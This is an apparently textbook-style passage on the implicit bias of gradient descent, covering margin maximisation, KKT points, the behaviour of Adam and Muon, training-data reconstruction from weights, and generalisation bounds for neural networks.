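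In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) study gradient flow on homogeneous networks. They assume that the total exponential loss falls below 1 at some point, which implies that every example is then classified correctly, since a misclassified example contributes at least 1. From then on, the loss tends to zero, the weights grow without limit, and every limit point of their direction is the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem. They prove the same for gradient descent with small steps if the network is smooth, and for the logistic loss with a suitable threshold.

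At such a KKT point there are multipliers μᵢ ≥ 0 with

θ = μ₁y₁∇Φ(θ; x₁) + … + μₙyₙ∇Φ(θ; xₙ),

where μᵢ = 0 unless yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) = 1. The weights are thus a combination of the output's gradients at the examples exactly on the margin, the support examples. For a linear classifier the gradient is the input itself, so the weights are a combination of training inputs, as in a support vector machine.

In the two-weight network, the constraint is ab ≥ 1 and the stationarity equation is (a, b) = μ(b, a). The only solutions are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The points (1, 1), (2, ½) and (100, 0.01) all have the same squared error, but the margin problem minimizes the length of (a, b), so only (1, 1) of these three solves it.

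The proof shows where the multipliers come from. Under gradient flow with the exponential loss, the velocity of the weights is the sum of the terms e^(−qᵢ)∇qᵢ. Lyu and Li replace the margin by a smoothed version, log(1/loss)/‖θ‖^k, and prove that

d(log smoothed margin)/ds ≥ k‖du/ds‖²,

where s = log‖θ‖ and u = θ/‖θ‖ is the direction. The smoothed margin has an upper limit but s doesn't, so there must be arbitrarily late times when the direction hardly changes. At those times the weights are nearly parallel to their velocity, which gives the stationarity equation with multipliers proportional to e^(−qᵢ). If the smallest q is 100 and another example has q = 110, the other example's multiplier is about 22,000 times smaller, and the ratio grows with the weights. In the limit, only the support examples count.

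This argument does not show that the direction converges. The direction can circle forever on a specially constructed smooth function, but Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, prove that it converges for homogeneous networks made of standard layers. Schechtman and Schreuder (2025), in *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks*, extend the analysis to SGD with constant steps on ReLU networks. They assume that the network already classifies the data correctly with a positive normalised margin, and prove that the direction approaches the set of critical points of that margin.

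Convergence can be extremely slow, since the length of the weight vector grows only like (log t)^(1/k). When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought the margin to about 0.0012 and the loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ in the same number of epochs.

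### How good is the KKT point?

Lyu and Li's theorem does not guarantee the largest margin, despite their paper's title. For linear classifiers the margin problem is convex, so a KKT point is optimal. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that gradient descent finds the maximum-margin direction in this case. For deeper networks the problem is usually nonconvex, so a KKT point may not be optimal.

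Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give an example with two hidden ReLUs and two training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label 1. Suppose unit A starts active on both inputs with a positive output weight, while unit B is active on neither. Unit B receives no gradient, so its weights never change. As unit A's weights grow, unit B's share of the parameter vector's length goes to zero, and the vector's direction converges to that of a KKT point where unit A has incoming weights (0, 2) and output weight 2, and all of unit B's weights are zero.

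The squared length of these weights is 8. If each unit handled one input, a squared length of about 3.9 would give the same margin, so the run reaches less than half the achievable normalised margin. We can make the gap as large as we like by choosing two inputs that are more nearly opposite.

The KKT point isn't even a local optimum. We can tilt unit A slightly towards one input and let unit B make up the shortfall on the other, which reduces the norm of the weights while keeping the margin. The first-order conditions still hold because unit B is like the two-weight network at its saddle, where changing either weight alone doesn't change the output. Training from a random start can lead to this KKT point, but for these two inputs the required starting pattern has a probability of only about 0.6% if the units' weights point in uniformly random directions.

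Vardi and colleagues also identify cases where the KKT point must be optimal:

| Network | KKT point reached by gradient flow |
|---|---|
| Fully connected linear, any depth | global optimum |
| Two-layer linear, some connections missing, no shared weights | global optimum if every hidden unit has nonzero incoming weights, otherwise possibly not even local |
| Two-layer ReLU, no shared weights | local optimum if every hidden unit receives a nonzero input on every example, otherwise possibly not even local |
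| Two-layer convolutional, linear or ReLU | possibly not even local, even with nonzero inputs |
| Three or more layers with some connections missing, linear or ReLU | possibly not even local, even with nonzero inputs |

Most of the counterexamples behind the table use specially chosen initial weights. One is a three-layer network with two separate paths from input to output, each a product of three weights, trained on the single input (1, 1). If all the weights start equal, the two paths contribute equally to the output throughout training, and the weights at the KKT point have a squared norm of about 3.8. Using only one path would reduce it to 3.

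For linear networks of any architecture, each layer of the KKT point is optimal with the other layers held fixed, so any improvement has to change at least two layers.

### Skip connections, Adam and Muon

Modern networks usually have biases or skip connections, which break homogeneity. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou et al., 2025) extends the theorem to nearly homogeneous networks, including ones with skip connections. For example, adding a bias c to the output of the two-weight network changes ab to ab + c, but the product dominates when all the weights are large. The paper proves that the direction of the weights converges to that of a KKT point of the margin problem for the dominant part alone. The training loss must first become small enough to compensate for the remaining terms, which is a stronger requirement than classifying every example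 correctly.

Changing the optimiser changes which norm of the weights appears in the margin problem. For a linear classifier with a single training input (2, 1) and label 1, gradient descent moves the weights along (2, 1), which maximises the margin for a given Euclidean norm. Sign descent moves them along (1, 1), which maximises the margin for a given maximum absolute weight.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove similar results for deep networks. Adam's limit direction is that of a KKT point for the largest absolute weight, and Muon's is that of a KKT point for the largest spectral norm of any layer. They assume that the direction converges to one with a positive margin, that the network is smooth, which excludes ReLU, and that the learning rate falls faster than t^(1/k − 1), which is t^(−2/3) for a three-layer network.

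The result for Adam changes if the learning rate stays constant. The follow-up *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, November 2026) shows that, for deep linear networks with more than two layers, no single squared norm gives a margin problem that fits Adam's runs on every data set and from every starting point. Each run instead approaches a KKT point of the margin problem for its own weighted Euclidean norm, which depends on the run's history.

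This happens because Adam's running average of squared gradients can't fall below β₂ times its previous value in one step. If the squared gradients shrink faster than that, old gradients dominate the average and the steps become shorter, which slows the fall in the loss. The two effects balance when each step multiplies the loss by about √β₂, so with β₂ = 0.999 the loss eventually halves about every 1,400 steps, almost regardless of the learning rate. The relative sizes of the averages for different weights then stop changing, and Adam behaves like gradient descent with a fixed scale for each weight.

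Implementation details matter for Muon too. In practice, Muon only approximates the step that sets all singular values to 1. It divides the gradient matrix by its length plus a small constant, typically 10⁻⁷, and then applies a polynomial five times. Once the gradient is much shorter than the constant, the update is nearly proportional to the gradient. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that in linear classification this version of Muon converges to the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent. But the proof requires a very small step size, below about 10⁻⁹ with the usual settings, no momentum, logistic loss and inputs of length 1. We can therefore infer little from it about training runs of ordinary length.

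### Reconstructing training images

In the KKT equation, an attacker who has the trained network knows θ and can compute ∇Φ for any input, so the unknowns are the training examples and their multipliers. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, search for candidate inputs xᵢ and multipliers μᵢ that minimise

‖θ − Σ μᵢyᵢ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖²,

plus penalties for negative multipliers and for pixel values outside the allowed range. They use at least twice as many candidates as training examples and give half of them each label. They leave out the condition that support examples have a margin of exactly 1, because the scale of the trained weights is arbitrary.

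In a test with 20 points on a circle, the method recovered all 20, with some noise. The main experiments used three-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 units in each hidden layer, trained on 500 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, this gives about 4.1 million equations, one per weight, while the 500 images contain about 1.5 million pixel values. The networks trained for a million epochs, until the loss was below 10⁻⁶. The search recovered dozens of training images from the weights alone, slightly noisy but clearly recognisable.

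Good reconstructions came from examples on or near the margin, which is consistent with the theory. The other examples have multipliers of zero, so the equation contains no information about them. Larger training sets made reconstruction harder. The method also worked on a network with biases in all its hidden layers, which the original theorem does not cover.

The experiment overstates what an attacker could do, because Haim and colleagues picked the best results from 100 searches per network by comparing them with the real training images, which an attacker would not have. Their best results also needed unusually small initial weights in the first layer. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) removed this requirement by training with weight decay. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), reconstruction attacks of this kind have worked only on training sets of up to a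 few thousand examples, and mostly on simple fully connected networks.

The equations can also have more than one solution. In the two-weight network with a = b, they reduce to μyx = 1, so with label 1 the input could be 1 with multiplier 1, or 2 with multiplier ½. Even with more weights than unknowns, the solution may not be unique. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) studies two-layer ReLU networks whose training examples all lie on the margin. It splits each example into two points along a direction orthogonal to all the inputs, and proves that the new set also satisfies the KKT conditions. The hidden units' weights are combinations of the training inputs, so moving an input in such a direction doesn't change the network's output. If the two points lie equally far on either side of the original and split its multiplier equally, together they produce the same weights. The points can be arbitrarily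 far from the real example. Such directions always exist for 500 images with 3,072 pixel values each, which suggests that prior knowledge, such as the allowed pixel range, can be important for finding the real images.

Testing whether a known example was in the training set is easier than reconstructing it. *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (2024) gives conditions under which, for high-dimensional data, a network at a KKT point has outputs at least as large as the margin for training examples and much smaller outputs for new ones. An attacker can then use the size of the output to tell training examples from new ones, even if the weights are only close to a KKT point. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (2026) reports that the choice of optimiser affects how much an attacker can reconstruct. Choosing a different optimiser gives no formal privacy guarantee, unlike differentially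 private training, which limits the influence of each example.

### Learned features under weight decay

With an L2 penalty on the weights, a classifier can have finite stationary points even when it fits all its data. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, use the stationarity condition to describe what each layer has learned. Let W be the weight matrix of one layer, hᵢ the layer's input on example i, and gᵢ the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ. If the penalty is (λ/2)‖W‖², then at any stationary point

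WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) · (g₁h₁ᵀ + … + gₙhₙᵀ).

The matrix WᵀW shows which input directions the layer amplifies. The one-line proof is to set the gradient with respect to W to zero, multiply by Wᵀ and apply the chain rule.

We can check the formula on the two-weight network with squared error and λ = ½, which has a stationary point at a = b ≈ 0.71. The first layer has h = 1 and W = a. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is (ab − 1)ab = −¼, so the formula gives a² = ¼/½ = ½, which matches a ≈ 0.71.

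Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested the formula on five-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At the end of training, the formula's two sides were highly correlated in every layer. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply only near convergence, as expected of an identity that holds only at stationary points. The formula therefore describes the finished network better than it describes how the features develop during training.

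According to an older conjecture, the Neural Feature Ansatz, WᵀW is proportional to a power of a matrix built from the gradients of the network's output. The conjecture usually agrees well with trained networks, but Boix-Adsera and colleagues construct a case where it fails. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and almost every input is (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input the output is sensitive only to x₁ and x₂, but the trained weights concentrate on x₃ and x₄, whose product has the larger coefficient. After a million steps of Adam, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994 for the stationarity formula and below 0.068 for the conjecture.

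They also used the formula to learn features without a neural network. Their algorithm alternates between fitting a kernel method, which predicts from similarities between data points, and updating a matrix W that determines which input directions count towards similarity. On 120 tabular data sets, its average test accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 85.1% when the update used the older conjecture and 83.7% without feature learning.

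The formula holds at every stationary point of the penalised loss, including useless ones such as the origin of the two-weight network, where both sides are zero. The formula requires the L2 penalty to be part of the objective, so it need not hold for AdamW, whose decoupled weight decay leads to different fixed points.

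## Does stationarity on the training data say anything about new data?

A point that is nearly stationary on the training data is also nearly stationary for new data from the same source if the training examples greatly outnumber the weights. If training uses each example only once, the convergence theorem for SGD applies directly to new data. Large networks trained with many passes over their data usually meet neither condition, and they can fit every training example while doing badly on new ones.

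So far, the loss has mostly been an average over n training examples. Statisticians call this the empirical loss, F_S, and contrast it with the population loss F, the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. By the triangle inequality,

‖∇F(x)‖ ≤ ‖∇F_S(x)‖ + ‖∇F(x) − ∇F_S(x)‖.

Theorems about optimisation bound the first term on the right. The second term, the gap between the two gradients, depends on the data.

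Suppose the targets of the two-weight network are 1 plus random noise with variance s², and let ȳ be the average target over n training examples. The empirical loss is minimized where ab = ȳ and the population loss where ab = 1. Both have a saddle at the origin. The difference between their gradients has length |ȳ − 1|·√(a² + b²), which is typically about s/√n times the length of the weight vector. With s = 1 and n = 100, this is about 0.14 near (1, 1) and about 10 near (100, 0.01).

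### Uniform convergence of gradients

For weights chosen before anyone sees the data, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But trained weights depend on the data, so the gap at those weights could be unusually large. A uniform convergence theorem rules this out by bounding the gap at all weights simultaneously.

Mei, Bai and Montanari (2016), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, prove such a bound for smooth losses with p weights confined to a ball of fixed radius. Once n is at least Cp log p, the gap is, with high probability, at most

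τ√(Cp log n / n)

everywhere in the ball. Here τ measures the noise in the gradients of single examples, and C grows only logarithmically with the radius. The proof covers the ball with a fine grid. The number of grid points grows exponentially with p, while the chance of a large gap at any one of them falls exponentially with n, so n has to exceed p by a logarithmic factor. Between grid points, limits on the curvature keep the gradients from changing much.

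A similar bound holds for the Hessians. If the population loss has no Hessian eigenvalue close to zero at any nearly stationary point, then with enough data the stationary points of the training loss match those of the population loss one to one, minima with minima and saddles with saddles. The two-weight loss doesn't meet this condition, because its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at every point on the hyperbola of minima.

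*The Landscape of Deep Learning Algorithms* (2017) applies the same idea to deep linear networks. It states that, with enough data, every ε-stationary point of the empirical loss is 2ε-stationary for the population loss. The saddle at the origin is stationary for both losses, so it doesn't follow that such a point is close to the optimum, although the paper says it does.

For large networks, the bound is too weak to use. With 1.65 million weights and 50,000 training images, the bound is about 19 even if C and τ equal 1, and the theorem would require more than 23 million images. Mei and colleagues also cover problems with more weights than examples, but they assume that the true solution has few nonzero weights and add a penalty that favours such solutions.

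Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization*, bound the gap between the training and population gradients by a constant times 1/√n for certain smooth models, including a single sigmoid unit. The constant depends on the length of the weight vector rather than the number of weights. They also show that the population loss of these models satisfies an inequality similar to the PL inequality. A small gradient on the training data then implies a nearly optimal population loss, even if the empirical loss does not satisfy the inequality.

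The bound fails for a single ReLU with loss relu(−w·x). Suppose each input is (e₀ + eⱼ)/√2, where the coordinate e₀ is common to all inputs and eⱼ is chosen at random from a huge number of other coordinates. Suppose also that, for some t > 0, the weight vector w is −t on e₀, 2t on each eⱼ that occurs in the training set, and zero elsewhere. Then w·x is positive on every training example, so the training loss and its gradient are exactly zero. A fresh input almost certainly has an eⱼ that isn't in the training set, so w·x is negative and the population gradient has length about 0.71, however small t is.

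The problem is smaller with a smooth activation. If ‖w‖ is at most 1, then t is below 1/(2√n), so w·x is close to zero on both old and new inputs. If the activation's slope changes by no more than its input does, the two slopes differ by at most about 0.7/√n. Foster and colleagues prove a bound for the ReLU by assuming that few training inputs lie near its kink, but in their example the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as much data.

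### Stability instead of uniformity

We don't need to bound the gap everywhere. *Analysis of a Two-Layer Neural Network via Displacement Convexity* (2019) points out that only the landscape along the path of training matters. Stability arguments use this by bounding how much the result of training changes when one training example changes.

Lei (2022), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems*, calls an algorithm β-stable in gradients if replacing one training example changes the returned weights in a way that shifts the gradient on any example by at most about β on average. The expected gap between the training and population gradients is then at most of order β + 1/√n for n training examples, with no dependence on the number of weights. For SGD on smooth losses, this gives a population gradient of order n^(−1/6), or 0.1 for a million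 examples if we ignore constants.

*Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to gradient noise with infinite variance. If the noise has only a finite p-th moment for some p between 1 and 2, the term 1/√n becomes n^(−(p−1)/p), which is n^(−1/3) for p = 1.5. For losses with kinks, the paper also proves a bound that shows when the returned point is Goldstein stationary for the population loss. This bound, too, does not depend on the number of weights.

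Stability can't be the whole explanation for why networks do well on new data. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) constructs cases in which a model fits its training data and generalises well, but the kind of stability the paper studies gives no useful bound.

### A single pass over fresh data

When SGD uses each example only once, the current weights don't depend on the next minibatch, so the minibatch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient. The convergence theorem of Ghadimi and Lan then applies to the population loss. With n examples, the population gradient is of order n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, this is about 0.03 for a million examples, compared with 0.1 from the stability argument. The earlier bound of 16 billion steps becomes 16 billion examples. As before, the guarantee holds only on average and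 for a randomly chosen iterate.

The argument fails on a second pass, because the weights now depend on every example. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, study nonsmooth convex losses. One pass with a step size of order 1/√n gives an excess population loss of order 1/√n, which is optimal. In the worst case, a second pass with the same step size raises the excess loss to a constant that doesn't shrink as n grows.

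Reusing training data usually harms ordinary networks less. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) compared image classifiers that reused a fixed training set with the same classifiers trained on fresh examples at every step, and found only a small difference in performance on new data in realistic settings. In those settings, how well a network does on new data depends largely on how fast it would learn from an endless supply of examples.

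Language models have mostly trained on a single pass over their data, as the OPEN-1B run did, but developers are running short of new text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated data lose nearly all their value after a few passes, and that still more passes raise the loss on held-out text. The limit depends on the data and the training recipe:

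- *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) finds that the number of useful passes increases with the size of the data set.
- *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) adapted its training recipe to repetition, for instance by packing the documents into new sequences on each pass. For a model with 153 million weights, the best checkpoint moved from pass 112 to pass 240, with a lower validation loss.
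- In fine-tuning on long worked solutions, many passes over a few examples can even beat one pass over more examples with the same number of updates, according to *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

### Perfect fits that fail on new data

Even a global minimum of the empirical loss can perform poorly on new data. Suppose the two-weight network has a second input x₂ with its own weight c, so its output is ab + cx₂, and the target is still 1. Let x₂ be zero in 99% of examples and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal probability. In a training set of 50 examples, there is about a 60% chance that x₂ is zero in every example, in which case c has no effect on the empirical loss. The point a = b = 1, c = 10 is then a global minimum on the training data, but its population loss is ½, the same as that of a network that always outputs zero.

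Gradient descent never changes c in this example, so its starting value determines how good the solution is. An L2 penalty would shrink c towards zero.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that a real network can fit its training data perfectly and still do no better than chance on new data. They trained an Inception network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, first with the true labels and then with random ones. Training accuracy reached 100% in both cases with the same training settings. Test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with the random labels, about what guessing among ten classes would give. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

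*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that networks could not have fitted the random labels if they could represent only simple functions, so such a limit cannot explain why they generalise. Zhang and colleagues note that the experiment also rules out explanations based on uniform stability, because that property of an algorithm does not depend on the labels.

But no weights could have done well on new images with random labels. The experiment therefore leaves open whether weights that fit the true labels perfectly can still do badly on new images, and whether training would find such weights. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) answered both questions in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels, gave the copies random labels, and trained a network until it fitted them. They then trained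 from those weights on the original images with the true labels. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case.

| Added to plain SGD | Test accuracy from a random start | Test accuracy from the adversarial start |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| L2 penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
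| data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Plain SGD changed the weights by only about 21% of their final length when it began from the adversarial start, compared with 95% from a random start. Like c in the small example, much of what the network had memorised apparently had no effect on the training loss once the true labels were fitted, so training left it in place.

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more than researchers had thought. Zhang and colleagues had found it unnecessary for good generalisation, but their runs started from random weights, where plain SGD also does reasonably well in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The momentum result fits the conclusion less well, because momentum alone nearly closed the gap between the two starts without adding a penalty or moving the stationary points of the loss. Which perfect fit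 training reaches therefore depends on the whole path of training. Results about margins partly describe which fit that is, but only for certain networks and late in training.

### Generalisation without convergence

In many large runs the weights keep moving, so there may be no final point to analyse. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* instead considers the long-run average of the loss on each example. Let β be the largest change in this average, on any example, when one training example is replaced by another. If the loss never exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

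population average ≤ training average + β + 2(nβ + M)·√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 50,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the population average exceeds the training average by at most about 0.024 if β = 1/n. If β = 1/√n, the bound is about 2.7, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Changing an example may lead to completely different weights, as long as the average losses stay close.

The theorem assumes that these averages are the same from almost every starting point. In the plain SGD runs of Liu and colleagues, test accuracy still depended heavily on the starting point after 350 passes, which gives reason to doubt the assumption. It looks more plausible for the networks in the paper's own experiments, which were trained with momentum.

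The paper also argues that β is smaller when the loss settles into its long-run distribution faster. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with partly corrupted labels, runs with a larger gap between training and test loss had more strongly correlated fluctuations in test loss. But computing this correlation requires the test loss, so it cannot replace a test set.

*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz et al., 2026) bounds the worst gap between population and empirical loss over the set where training ends up wandering. The bound depends on the set's effective number of directions, called the "sharpness dimension". This is calculated from the logarithms of the factors by which one step of gradient descent stretches or shrinks small displacements. It is the number of logarithms that can be added, largest first, before the sum becomes negative, counting a fraction of the last one. With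 logarithms 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, the first two add up to 0.1, and a quarter of the third cancels this, so the sharpness dimension is 2.25.

The main term in the bound grows with the square root of this dimension divided by n. Tuci and colleagues emphasise that the dimension is smaller than the number of weights, but the bound is useful only if the dimension is much smaller than the number of examples. Another term, which measures how much the set reveals about the training data, must also be small. Their experiments test correlations, not the value of the bound. For GPT-2, the sharpness dimension rose fairly consistently with the gap between training and test loss. Ordinary sharpness did not track the gap reliably, and with AdamW it was lower in runs with larger gaps.

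### From population loss to usefulness

A low population loss is only as useful as the loss function. Mei and colleagues, for example, analyse regression with Tukey's loss, which rises with the size of an error up to a cutoff and stays at 1 beyond it. If 1% of cases have errors beyond the cutoff, they add 0.01 to the population loss and nothing to the gradient, whether the errors exceed the cutoff slightly or by a factor of a million. This helps if the extreme cases are recording mistakes but not if they are the cases that matter most, and the theorem about stationary points is the same in both situations.

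More data doesn't correct an objective that measures the wrong thing. If a faulty instrument doubles every target of the two-weight network, the population loss is lowest where ab = 2, and fresh examples only bring the weights closer to that curve. Likewise, a language model's pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts the text in its corpus, including the false statements. In reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, the objective is the probability that the checker accepts an answer, and the checker may accept wrong ones.
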